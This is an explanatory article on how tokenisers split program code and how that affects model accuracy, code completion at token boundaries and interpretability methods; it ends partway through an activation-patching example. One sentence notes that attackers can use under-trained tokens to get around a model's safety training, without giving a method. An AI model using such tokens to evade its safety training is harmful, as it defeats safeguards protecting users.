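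These clusters don't reflect what the symbols do in the program. In Python, `[::-1]` reverses a list, and the minus sign belongs to the 1. The cl100k pattern splits this code into the pieces `[::-`, `1` and `]`, which groups the minus sign with the bracket and colons instead.

A symbol can also join the name after it. In Java code, `(String` and `.toCharArray` can each be one token. Llama 3's and Qwen's patterns have the same letter rule as cl100k, while DeepSeek V3 has a separate rule that joins a punctuation mark to the English letters after it. "String" may therefore have different ids at the start of a line, after a space and after a bracket, much like "world" with and without a space.

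### Names

Most variable and function names contain more than one word. Java programmers usually write them in camelCase, with a capital letter at the start of each new word, while Python programmers use snake_case, with underscores between words. *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) notes that BPE often breaks long names such as `getUserDetails` into several tokens.

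GPT-2 and cl100k treat a run of letters as one piece, whether upper or lower case, so only the learned merges determine where a camelCase name splits. Llama 3 splits `sortedLst` into `sorted`, `L` and `st`, which separates the capital from the rest of its word. It splits `sorted_lst` into just two tokens, `sorted` and `_lst`. The examples below, also from Li and colleagues, show how much the tokens can depend on the naming style. Each name follows a space, which is part of its first token.

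| Name | Tokens | Same name in another style | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sortedLst` | sorted · L · st | `sorted_lst` | sorted · _lst |
| `input_clipboard` | input · _clip · board | `inputClipboard` | input · Clipboard |
| `string_xor` | string · _xor | `StringXor` | String · X · or |
| `triangle_area` | triangle · _area | `TRIANGLE_AREA` | TRI · ANGLE · _AREA |

Neither style is always better. The underscore keeps "lst" in one piece but splits "clipboard". Capitals split "triangle", probably because the word is much rarer in upper case.

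Both rules for letters in the o200k_base pattern match any capitals first and then lower-case letters, so a piece ends wherever a capital follows a lower-case letter. `sortedLst` becomes `sorted` and `Lst`, and `getUserDetails` becomes `get`, `User` and `Details`. The rules don't separate an abbreviation from a capitalised word that follows it. In `getHTTPStatus`, they match the S of "Status" as one more capital after "HTTP", so the pieces are `get` and `HTTPStatus`.

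*TokEval* measures how well a tokeniser's cuts match the grammar of code. It parses code in 15 programming languages and checks whether the smallest units of the syntax tree start and end at token boundaries. *LangMAP* (2026) used this kind of score to test a method that adapts tokenisation to the language of the text. The score rose in all 72 combinations of eight open tokenisers and nine programming languages, by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose by 0.030 for brackets and other delimiters, but by only 0.003 for keywords. The share of programmer-defined names that take more than one token fell by 0.009. These improvements are small, and they don't show whether a model's answers get better.

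### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

BPE counts how often a pair of pieces occurs, but not where. A string that one project repeats ten thousand times counts the same as one that occurs once in each of ten thousand projects. If the sample used to train a tokeniser includes a repetitive project, that project's strings can enter the vocabulary even if they rarely appear in the model's training data. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, and "SolidGoldMagikarp" is the best-known case from ordinary text.

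*From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) gives an example from StarCoder2, an open code model with about 49,000 tokens. Its token 48263 appears to be a variable or function name built from the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor", with "ipsum" misspelt as "ipum". Because of the misspelling, even another project with the same placeholder in a name could not use the token. The vocabulary also contains all the intermediate pieces from which BPE built this token, and many of those are under-trained too.

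Under-trained tokens waste space in the vocabulary. Chizhov and colleagues add that these tokens can cause hallucinations, because the model hasn't learned what context they belong in, and that attackers can use them to get around a model's safety training.

To find such tokens, Chizhov and colleagues used a program called magikarp, by Sander Land and Max Bartolo. It compares each token's vector with the vectors of tokens that are known to be unused, since a vector close to those has probably changed little during training. They then sorted the closest 2% of each vocabulary into types:

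| Type of token | StarCoder2 3B | CodeGemma 7B | Qwen2.5 Coder 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of variables or functions, or parts of them | 44.0% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Other words in Latin letters, including all capitals | 33.3% | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| Punctuation | 12.2% | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| Non-Latin words or characters | 2.6% | 60.9% | 92.9% |

CodeGemma and Qwen have much larger vocabularies that cover many human languages, and most of their suspect tokens come from those languages. The table can't show which model has the most under-trained tokens, because the sample was 2% of each model's vocabulary.

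The remedy that Chizhov and colleagues propose, source-attributed BPE, changes how the tokeniser chooses its merges. Ordinary BPE ranks pairs by their frequency F. Their version also counts the number of repositories R and the number of programming languages L in which a pair occurs, and ranks pairs by a product such as:

```
F · log R · L
```

Suppose one pair occurs 10,000 times in a single repository, and another occurs 1,000 times across 100 repositories and five languages. Ordinary BPE would merge the more frequent pair first. Under the new formula that pair scores zero, because log 1 is 0, and the other scores about 23,000 (using natural logarithms). Another option is to keep the old ranking but skip any pair that occurs in too few repositories or languages. A merged token can't occur in more repositories than its parts do, so skipping one merge also rules out the longer tokens built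 from it.

Chizhov and colleagues trained tokenisers with 32,768 entries on 36,052 files in 18 programming languages. With ordinary BPE, tokens from single projects appeared within the first 5,000 merges, including "PHPFHIR" from a PHP project and "chordie" from a collection of guitar tools. For each multilingual tokeniser, they then trained a model with 100 million parameters and tested the 646 tokens that looked most suspicious. They prompted the model to repeat each token and counted a failure if the model gave that token a probability below 1%.

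| | Ordinary BPE | F · log R · L |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that failed, out of 646 | 640 | 44 |
| Vocabulary entries used at least once in new code | 29,240 | 31,567 |
| Bytes per token in new code | 3.623 | 3.642 |
| Three-digit numbers with their own token | 517 | 804 |

Almost all the tokens tested under ordinary BPE failed, so untested tokens may fail too. Most of the tokens that still failed under the new method are fragments that BPE has to create while building common words, such as "OOLEAN" for "BOOLEAN". The new code came from GitHub projects started after the training data ended, so a closer fit to familiar files can't fully explain the better coverage of that code. Text compression improved by only about half a per cent. Once trained, the new tokeniser encodes text like any other BPE tokeniser, so existing software can use it.

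We don't know whether it makes a model better at programming, because Chizhov and colleagues tested only models too small for coding benchmarks.

### Reformatting a program without changing its meaning

Li and colleagues built a test framework called TokDrift. They reformatted programs without changing their meaning and checked whether models still solved the same tasks.

For example, the tokeniser splits the function call `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot changes the tokens to `.` and ` factorial` without changing what the program does. When a model translated the original program into another language, it named a function "comb" but later called it "combin", so the translation failed. The model translated the program correctly when the space was added.

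The experiment tested nine open models, with a small, a medium and a large one from each of the Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families. The largest had 70 billion parameters. All were released in 2024 or earlier, and current coding models are much stronger. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating a prompt would not by itself change the answer.

Li and colleagues used 1,546 Java and Python programs from eight benchmarks for three tasks. In bug fixing, the model had to correct a faulty program. In translation, it had to convert Java to Python or the reverse. In summarisation, it had to describe a program in words and then write a working program from its own description. For all three tasks, an answer counted as correct only if the resulting code passed every test.

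The 24 rewrite rules were applied one at a time. Six change the style of names, for example from camelCase to snake_case. The other 18 insert a space where the grammar allows one, such as between a closing bracket and a semicolon. Two of these 18 add a space after almost every operator or bracket.

### Two ways to measure the effect

Li and colleagues first compared accuracy before and after applying each rule. The average change across the nine models ranged from −2.90 to +0.32 percentage points. Llama 3 8B had the largest drop, from 43.15% to 34.88% on Java, after the most general spacing rule. The same rule lowered the largest Qwen model's accuracy by only 0.13 points and raised the smallest Qwen model's by 0.52.

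A small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. If a rule affects 1,000 programs and turns 50 wrong answers into right ones and 40 right answers into wrong ones, accuracy on those programs rises by one point although 90 answers have changed. Accuracy also includes programs that a rule leaves unchanged because they don't contain the pattern it rewrites. Li and colleagues therefore defined sensitivity as the share of affected programs for which the answer flips between correct and incorrect, which is 9% in this example.

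Average sensitivity was 9.26% for the naming rules and 8.29% for the spacing rules, with both general spacing rules above 10%. The most disruptive of the specific spacing rules put a space between a dot and a name, inside an empty pair of brackets, or between an operator and a semicolon. The largest Qwen model had a reported flip rate of up to 60% under a single rule, but a rule that affects only a few programs can easily produce an extreme figure.

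Larger models were not consistently more stable:

| Sensitivity | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, naming rules | 11.48% | 10.68% | 9.43% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, naming rules | 7.73% | 7.95% | 8.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, naming rules | 9.88% | 8.95% | 8.95% |
| Llama 3, spacing rules | 10.22% | 10.99% | 8.51% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, spacing rules | 7.07% | 8.87% | 5.71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, spacing rules | 8.36% | 8.71% | 6.26% |

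The largest model in each family handled extra spaces best, by a statistically significant margin. None of the differences between model sizes were statistically significant for the naming rules.

### Tokens or unfamiliar style?

Li and colleagues attribute these results to tokens that don't line up with the grammar. But every rule changes the text as well as the tokens, and most of the rewritten programs look unusual. A model may do worse on `run( )` than on `run()` because it has seen few programs written that way.

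To look into this, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a major source of training code, for the original and rewritten forms. They covered only some of the spacing rules, and the rewritten form was rarer for each of these rules. The table shows some of the counts alongside the average change in accuracy.

| Rewrite | Language | Frequency of the new form, relative to the old | Change in accuracy (points) |
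|---|---|---|---|
| `).` to `) .` | Java | 0.06% | −0.16 |
| `()` to `( )` | Python | 0.09% | −0.72 |
| `()` to `( )` | Java | 0.14% | −1.09 |
| `);` to `) ;` | Java | 0.57% | −0.07 |
| `):` to `) :` | Python | 1.84% | −0.02 |
| `.name` to `. name` | Java | 16.22% | −1.15 |
| `.name` to `. name` | Python | 37.94% | −0.62 |

Rarity alone doesn't explain these figures. A space after a dot is far more common than a space inside empty brackets, yet it does about as much harm. This comparison is rough because some rules affect many more programs than others. In the `.factorial` example, the less common form led to the better answer.

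Another analysis comes closer to isolating the tokens. Some rewrites change how a name breaks into fragments, as when `sorted`, `L` and `st` become `sorted` and `_lst`, while others leave the fragments as they were. Li and colleagues compared the two groups for the largest model in each family:

| Sensitivity | Fragments unchanged | Fragments changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, naming rules | 8.13% | 11.21% |
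| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, naming rules | 6.58% | 10.57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, naming rules | 6.61% | 10.82% |
| Llama 3 70B, spacing rules | 7.24% | 11.89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, spacing rules | 5.09% | 7.37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, spacing rules | 5.80% | 7.12% |

Both groups contain programs in an unusual style, so the higher rates on the right suggest that the tokens matter too. However, a long program with many names is more likely to contain a name whose fragments change, and it may also be harder to begin with. The rates on the left are also far from zero. For the Qwen model, the paper's counts imply that about two thirds of the flips under the spacing rules happened in programs whose fragments had not changed. The added spaces still changed other tokens in those programs, for example from `():` to `()` and ` :`.

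Li and colleagues also examined the vectors inside the Qwen model. At each layer, they compared the vector at the last token of each changed stretch of code with the one from the original version. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. The similarity was almost 0 at the input, rose in the middle layers, where it mostly stayed stable, and fell again at the output. Evidently the model comes to represent the two versions similarly for most rules.

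They conclude that the problem starts in the early embeddings. The low similarity at the input is weak evidence for that, because different tokens have different embeddings and would start far apart even if the change did no harm. Activation patching could show whether the early vectors cause the wrong answers, but the study did not use it.

Two spacing rules, which turn `).` into `) .` and `()` into `( )`, had low similarity in the middle layers as well. The spaced forms are the rarest in the GitHub search, so the model may treat them differently because they are unfamiliar, regardless of their tokens.

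A cleaner test would keep the text the same and change only the token ids, as *Broken Tokens?* did for digits. Li and colleagues did not run such a test or measure how often answers flip after other harmless edits, such as an added comment, so it is hard to say how much of the 8% to 9% is specific to tokenisation.

In 2023, Nadezhda Chirkova and Sergey Troshin proposed a tokeniser meant to bring tokens closer to the syntax of programs. According to Li and colleagues, it needed fewer tokens while preserving the model's performance, so the model takes less computation to run. This is some indirect evidence that badly placed cuts are not a major cause of wrong answers, because if they were, performance should have improved.

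## When a prompt ends inside a token

Autocomplete tools in code editors send a model the program up to the programmer's cursor. The cursor is often inside what the tokeniser would normally keep as one token, such as part of a name or a cluster of symbols. Models tend to continue such prompts badly, even when the next character is obvious. This is called the partial token problem or the prompt boundary problem.

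Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023) wrote an early description of this problem in *The Art of Prompt Design*, and Guidance, a library for controlling language models, hosts a version with the code. They gave StableLM 3B, a small open model, a prompt that ended in `http:`. The model added a space and then `//www.google.com`, which made the address invalid. When the prompt left out the colon, the model wrote a valid address. When the model picked its tokens at random according to their probabilities, one of five attempts with the colon began a valid address, compared with all five without it.

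StableLM's tokeniser splits `http://` into `http` and `://`, so the model had learned web addresses in that form. It had also seen `:` as a separate token many times, but never before `//`. The model therefore treats a separate `:` as evidence that the next characters do not form a longer token with it. The vocabulary has 33 longer tokens that start with a colon, including `://`, and ending the prompt with `:` makes all of them unlikely.

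Even the prompt ending in `http` biases the model. Because `https` is a single token, a separate `http` suggests that no "s" follows, and none of the five addresses began with `https`. About 70% of StableLM's 10,000 most common tokens are the beginning of some longer token, so most prompts bias the model in this way. This usually does little harm, because the longer token was not the likely continuation anyway.

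### The condition

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, state when a prompt is safe. If "encode" stands for the tokeniser and the plus sign for joining, the following must hold:

```
encode(prompt) + encode(continuation) = encode(prompt + continuation)
```

The right-hand side is the canonical tokenisation of the whole text, which is the only form the model was trained on. If the left-hand side differs, some token in the canonical version crosses the end of the prompt, and the model can no longer produce it.

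Their example is the prompt " natural language processin" with the continuation "g", in Llama 3.2 1B.

| Encoding | Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Together | `␣natural · ␣language · ␣processing` | 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Separately | `␣natural · ␣language · ␣process · in · g` | 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Both rows spell the same text, but the model assigns the second a probability about 30 million times lower. Most of that gap arises before the "g". After " natural language", the model gives `␣processing` a probability of 0.788 and the sequence `␣process`, `in` a probability of 0.0000135. When the user's prompt ends in "processin", it already contains those pieces, so the completion depends on the next step, where `g` has a probability of 0.002.

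The model's own probabilities show how far off this is. The model assigns a far higher probability to `␣processing` than to `␣process · in`, and both fit what the user typed. Weighting the two by their probabilities puts the chance that the next letter is "g" above 99.99%.

The probability of `g` is small but not zero. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that models give some probability to non-canonical sequences even though none occur in the training data. It also reports that ruling out these sequences made several models better at predicting new text.

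English prose rarely has this problem, because pre-tokenisation attaches each space to the word after it. A prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space therefore ends at a token boundary. With a trailing space, the prompt already contains the first character of the next token. StableLM continued "I read a book about " with "~~the~~ the history of the world", but wrote a normal sentence without the trailing space. The same problem should affect numbers in tokenisers with three-digit tokens. A prompt that ends in "12" suggests that the number is not 127, since 127 would have been one token.

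### How often code has such boundaries

To find out how common these boundaries are, Xu and colleagues took 200 pieces of code in each of six programming languages. They counted how often the end of a punctuation mark fell inside a token. These are the percentages:

| Tokeniser | Python | Java | JavaScript | Go | PHP | Ruby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, Llama 3, OLMo 2 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 55.8 | 52.5 | 62.4 |
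| Hunyuan | 66.3 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 53.2 | 51.3 | 59.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 65.7 | 62.1 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 51.0 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 57.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma | 25.1 | 24.9 | 23.8 | 16.2 | 32.8 | 17.0 |

Most of these tokenisers merge symbols freely, as in `):` or `():⏎`, which explains the high figures. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token. In German, 3% to 38% of the boundaries between the parts of compound words fall inside a token.

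The percentages for code describe the text, not where programmers pause. Someone who types `():` in one go never asks for a completion after the first bracket. But programmers also pause in the middle of names, which this count leaves out.

### The repeat-after-me test

Xu and colleagues then measured how such a boundary affects a model's answer. They wanted a task with only one correct continuation, so they showed the model a text, asked it to repeat the text, and supplied the first part of the repetition. For code, the texts came from 300 entries in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and the supplied part ended after a punctuation mark that fell inside a token. In the control condition, it ended just before that token.

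The models always output the most probable next token. An answer counted as correct if it completed the interrupted token or, in the control condition, contained the whole token.

| Model | Prompt ends before the token | Prompt ends inside the token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 88.48% | 5.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.23% | 5.20% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 99.28% | 6.65% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.56% | 3.95% |
| Mistral Nemo | 99.76% | 4.96% |

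All the models could copy the code quite well or almost perfectly, but they failed nearly every time when the prompt included one or more extra characters of the correct answer. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 83.4 percentage points (one table in the paper prints 87.6, which doesn't match the accuracies next to it).

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to repeat code containing `def reverse_words(s)`. When the prompt stopped after `reverse_words`, the model continued correctly with `(s)`. When the prompt stopped after the opening bracket, the model wrote a closing bracket, which left the function without its input. Other common mistakes were an extra space, as in ` append` instead of `.append`, and a skipped character.

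Accuracy depends only on the model's first choice, so it can fall sharply even when the correct token loses only a moderate amount of probability. If the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the correct token became about 1,900 times less likely in Qwen3-32B but only about ten times less likely in Gemma. Gemma's accuracy still dropped by more than 95 points.

In every family with several sizes, the larger models had losses at least as great as the smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that a larger model has learned its tokeniser's patterns more thoroughly and therefore gives `g` a lower probability after `␣process · in`, but they didn't test this. The largest model in their main results has 32 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

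Repeating a text is an artificial task, so they also gave the models an instruction and the start of a program that carries it out. More than one continuation can be correct in this task, which lowers the scores in both conditions. Accuracy still fell from 36–76% to 2–6%.

### Whether the finished program works

A model that misses the expected next character may still write a correct program in another way. In *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion*, Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this by cutting off correct solutions at various points, letting a model complete them, and running each completed program against its tests.

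One prompt stopped at `re` in a function that should return the three largest numbers in a list. The obvious continuation is `turn`, but `return` is a single token. The model treated `re` as the name of a new variable and wrote `re = []`, followed by a loop. A continuation like this can still lead to a working program, but it often doesn't. These are the results on Python for StarCoder, an open code model from 2023:

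| Where the prompt stops | Programs that pass |
|---|---|
| Inside a word | 30.25% |
| After the last complete word before it | 53.40% |
| Inside a cluster of punctuation | 45.10% |
| At the control position for punctuation | 58.31% |

The losses of about 23 and 13 points are serious but much smaller than in the repeat-after-me test. The model has more ways to recover from a cut inside punctuation than it has in that strict test.

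StarCoder also did badly on the standard version of the benchmark, where nobody had cut the prompts on purpose. Those prompts end in a line break, which StarCoder's tokeniser often joins to the indentation that follows, so they can end partway through a token. StarCoder solved 7.5% of the Python problems without the correction that Athiwaratkun and colleagues propose, and 42.5% with it. Anyone comparing models on the uncorrected scores would have mistaken a problem with the prompts for a lack of programming skill.

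### Going back a token

Lundberg and Ribeiro's remedy is called token healing. The software removes the last token of the prompt and restricts the model's next token to those that begin with the removed text, so the user's text stays the same. For `http:`, it removes the colon and allows the 34 tokens that start with one. The model now chooses between `:` and `://` after `http`, as it did in training, and picks `://`.

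Removing one token is not always enough, although Mistral AI's documentation page *Tokenization* describes token healing as a complete solution that requires generating one token. The tokeniser splits "processin" into `␣process` and `in`, and healing removes only `in`. The model still can't write the single token `␣processing`, because `␣process` is already in place.

Token alignment, the correction from Athiwaratkun and colleagues, removes the last several tokens of the prompt, three by default. The model then generates the removed text again, while the software blocks every token that doesn't match it. For StarCoder, this raised the score from 30.25% to 56.58% for cuts inside a word, and from 45.10% to 59.35% for cuts inside punctuation. Both scores are slightly above those for the uncorrected control prompts, which contained less of the solution.

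However, going back too far can make the completion worse, because the model may rewrite the removed text with an unusual split and then have to continue from it.

### Considering every possible split

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ByteSampler, a method that avoids choosing a distance. ByteSampler collects all the canonical token sequences that begin with the user's text and in which only the last token may run past the end of that text. It arranges them as a tree, so that sequences with the same first tokens share a trunk. The model calculates the probability of each sequence, ByteSampler picks one at random according to those probabilities, and generation then continues normally. In the example above, it would nearly always pick the sequence with `␣processing`.

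The number of ways to split a text grows exponentially with its length. On samples of 100 characters, an earlier exact method that includes non-canonical splits, which the tokeniser would never produce, would need about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens of computation. Hayase and colleagues' method, ByteSampler, keeps the tree of possible splits small by leaving those out. A BPE sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical, so the program can discard a branch as soon as it finds a non-canonical pair. Only a limited stretch of the text after a token can affect how the tokeniser chooses it, so the remaining sequences differ only near the end of the prompt. In the same test, ByteSampler added 0.72 tokens of computation on average.

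The method leaves out any probability the model gives to non-canonical sequences. This should matter little, since models mostly generate canonical ones (*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, 2025).

Hayase and colleagues compared the methods by having OLMo 2 1B predict the next character in English documents cut at random points.

| Method | Correct | Extra tokens of computation |
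|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.5% | 0 |
| Going back one token (token healing) | 71.6% | 0.43 |
| Going back two tokens | 76.3% | 0.53 |
| Going back four tokens | 75.4% | 1.08 |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 1.72 |

Xu and colleagues also tried token healing and ByteSampler in their repeat-after-me test. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-32B:

| Condition | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
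| Prompt ends inside the token | 15.36% | 16.43% | 5.05% |
| Prompt ends before the token | 93.92% | 89.45% | 88.48% |
| Inside the token, with token healing | 99.08% | 83.16% | 94.09% |
| Inside the token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On code, ByteSampler needed 1.12 extra passes through the model per completion. It does better than ending the prompt before the token because it also uses the characters the user has already typed. Token healing works well on code and Chinese but leaves more errors in German.

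These corrections recover nearly all of the lost accuracy without changing the model. The model could evidently predict how the text continued, but the forced boundary kept it from writing that continuation.

### Splitting tokens during training

Developers can also train a model to handle unusual token boundaries. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a tokeniser with new tokens that combine punctuation and line breaks. A multi-line prompt without a final line break may then end inside one of these tokens, particularly in tests that first show the model a few solved examples. DeepSeek randomly split some of these combined tokens during training so that the model also saw their parts separately.

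The report doesn't compare models trained with and without the splitting, so its effect is unknown. Athiwaratkun and colleagues tested a broader version in which the tokeniser splits words at random during further training. The resulting model handled many partial tokens almost as well as one with token alignment, and combining the two methods worked better still. Lundberg and Ribeiro expect some bias to remain in any such model, because the usual split is still the most common one in its training text. Random splitting also increases the number of tokens in the training text. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping the standard tokenisation and correcting the prompt instead.

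### Chat and code completion

Most chatbot users never run into this problem. A special token separates their message from the reply and can't merge with ordinary text, so even if the message breaks off mid-word, the reply starts at a kind of boundary the model was trained on.

Mistral's first models marked conversation turns with ordinary text instead of special tokens, so a marker could in principle have merged with the words next to it. Mistral AI prevents this by encoding the user's message and the reply separately and then joining the token ids. The problem returns when a developer supplies the first words of the reply and asks the model to continue. It also affects base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation.

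Code completion has no such marker between the programmer's text and the model's. The model has to continue the same line, and sometimes the same word. Jackson (2025), in *Character Prefix Conditioning*, a post for the code editor Cursor, notes that simply tokenising the user's input gives wrong results when the cursor isn't at a token boundary. He asks readers for an algorithm that conditions on the typed characters and calls the model as few times as possible. An editor could instead drop the unfinished word from the prompt, but the model would then lose the letters already typed and might suggest a different word. It is also hard to tell from the text alone whether a punctuation token is unfinished.

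### Reading unusual splits

*Broken Tokens?* found that models can still read a prompt full of misplaced boundaries, even though a single one can do so much damage. The paper tested three instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, on 20 benchmarks. It kept the text of the questions the same but gave the models non-canonical tokens, either by splitting the usual tokens further at random or by making every character its own token. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept on average.

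| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Unusual splits can even help. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right description of a piece of code 68.6% of the time with its normal tokens and 82.9% with single characters. In the ten-digit arithmetic test described earlier, regrouping the digits raised the model's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. The researchers picked these tasks because they depend on spelling or digit grouping, so the gains don't carry over to questions in general.

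Base models do much worse. Given a question split into single-character tokens, the OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 base models wrote text in which at most 32% of the words were common English words. One answer to a recipe request began "I aam glade tio hear". The model had apparently detected that the prompt was a request, but its answer was in garbled English.

Two smaller tests support this reading. When asked to repeat a word that had been split unusually, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was right 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. Both were close to chance at telling a correctly spelt but oddly split word from a real misspelling (48.2% and 55.8%). The paper concludes that both versions recognise the word but take it to be misspelt. The base model continues in the same style, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to answer in clean English whatever the question looks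 like.

To find out which part of the training makes the difference, the researchers trained a small Llama base model on the same requests and answers with and without markers between them. After an unusually split request, 78.6% of the words the model wrote were common English words when it was trained with markers, compared with 7.0% without. A model seems to need a clear sign of where the oddly split text ends and its own begins.

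In the benchmark tests, the model reads non-canonical tokens, works out their meaning and then writes a new text in canonical tokens. A prompt that ends inside a token removes this separation between reading and writing, because the model has to continue the non-canonical sequence. After `␣process · in`, the correct next token is "g", but the model avoids it because it has learned never to produce non-canonical sequences. The same habit leads it to write canonical tokens in the benchmark tests, so the two results are compatible, as Xu and colleagues also point out.

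How well models handle unusual splits also depends on the language. *Broken Tokens?* found that the stronger of its three models were more robust, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found large differences between languages, models and tasks that a model's general strength doesn't explain. One factor is how finely the tokeniser normally splits text in each language.

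## Why the analysis of a model's inside starts from tokens

The experiments so far compared a model's input with its output. Interpretability researchers study the vectors in between. How a text splits into tokens determines how many vectors there are and which piece of text each one starts from.

The analysis starts from tokens because the model's architecture is organised around them. The model takes in token ids, updates one vector per token at every layer and ends with a score for each vocabulary entry. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so the two tokens of "Hello world" give 24 vectors, one for each layer and token position, not counting the embeddings. The model has no fixed place for a letter, a word or a clause, so anyone studying how it handles one of these must first work out which token positions to look at.

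If `():` is one token, the two brackets and the colon share a single vector at each layer. The closing bracket has no vector of its own that a researcher could copy or replace. A probe may still detect the bracket in the shared vector, but a researcher can't separate it from the colon by choosing a token position. Similarly, if 830 is one token, the 3 has no vector of its own.

This can make an experiment impossible to transfer from one model to another. In the well-known Greater-Than test, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a two-digit number above 41. GPT-2 splits the first year into 17 and 41, so the last two digits have their own position and the answer is a single token. Llama 3 splits it into 174 and 1, so an explanation of GPT-2 that refers to "the position of the last two digits" has no counterpart in Llama 3. In *Position-aware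 Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) report an accuracy of 100% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0% for Llama 3 8B, which mostly continued with whitespace. They suspect that Llama had never seen a two-digit token followed by another one. This is another case of the partial token problem, and the 0% doesn't show whether Llama can compare years.

### What each method takes from the token list

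An attention map shows the weights of one attention head as a grid, with the tokens of the text along both sides. Each filled cell contains the weight that one position gives to itself or an earlier one, so a text of ten tokens has 55 weights per head. If the tokeniser splits a name into three pieces, the name takes up three rows and three columns, and the researcher has to decide how to combine them.

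The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes its labels from the vocabulary. A logit is the raw score of a vocabulary entry, which the model normally calculates only from the final vector. The logit lens applies the same calculation to a vector from an earlier layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens for every layer and position. A newer version, the J-lens, first multiplies the vector by a matrix J. This matrix describes how a small change at that layer affects the final vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over many texts. With U for the table of output vectors, N for the model's last rescaling step and h for the vector under study, the two methods are:

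```
logit lens:   softmax( U · N(h) )
J-lens:       softmax( U · N(J · h) )
```

Both lists contain only single vocabulary entries. Gong, Huang and Wang (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first represent the concept of a black hole. At layer 24, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, which would fit "black coffee" as well as "black hole". Adding or averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this, because "hole black" would give the same result.

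A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that breaks a vector down into features, which are directions that ideally each stand for one recognisable property. It has two steps:

```
f  =  keep the largest entries of ( W_enc · (x − b_dec) + b_enc )
x̂  =  W_dec · f + b_dec
```

The first step turns the vector x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero. The second step tries to rebuild x from the few nonzero entries. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses SAEs whose list has 32,768 entries, of which about 128 are active at a time. A standard SAE processes each token position separately. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the tokens where it is most active, so the tokens provide both the data and the evidence for the label.

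Attribution graphs connect such features into an account of how the model produced one particular token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, replace the model's feed-forward steps with features from a related type of network. Each node for a feature also has a position, so the same feature at two tokens gives two nodes. Other nodes represent the input tokens, the candidate output tokens and the part of the computation that the features fail to reproduce. The strength of an arrow from node s to node t is

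```
A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)
```

where a_s is how active the first node is and w is the weight of the connection between the two on this prompt. To get fixed weights, the method keeps the attention pattern exactly as it was in the original run.

One example prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The tokeniser has a special token for capitals, so the target is the single token "dag". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letter in the right place, and these paths all meet at one position. If the tokeniser wrote D, A and G separately, the same acronym would need three graphs, one for each letter. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software removes the weakest. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and reduce the explained behaviour by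 about 20%.

### One patching experiment

Activation patching copies a vector from one run to another, so the researcher has to specify which position to copy from and which to copy to. This is easy to get wrong when the prompts have different lengths. For example, a model should complete "Mary paid 830 dollars to John. He thanked" with "Mary", and "Anna paid 8302 dollars to John. He thanked" with "Anna". We assume that the model splits numbers the way Llama 3 does and that each name and word is one token. ␣ again stands for a space.

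| Position | Source prompt | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary | Anna |
| 2 | ␣paid | ␣paid |
| 3 | ␣ | ␣ |
| 4 | 830 | 830 |
| 5 | ␣dollars | 2 |
| 6 | ␣to | ␣dollars |
| 7 | ␣John | ␣to |
| 8 | . | ␣John |
| 9 | ␣He | . |
| 10 | ␣thanked | ␣He |
| 11 | | ␣thanked |

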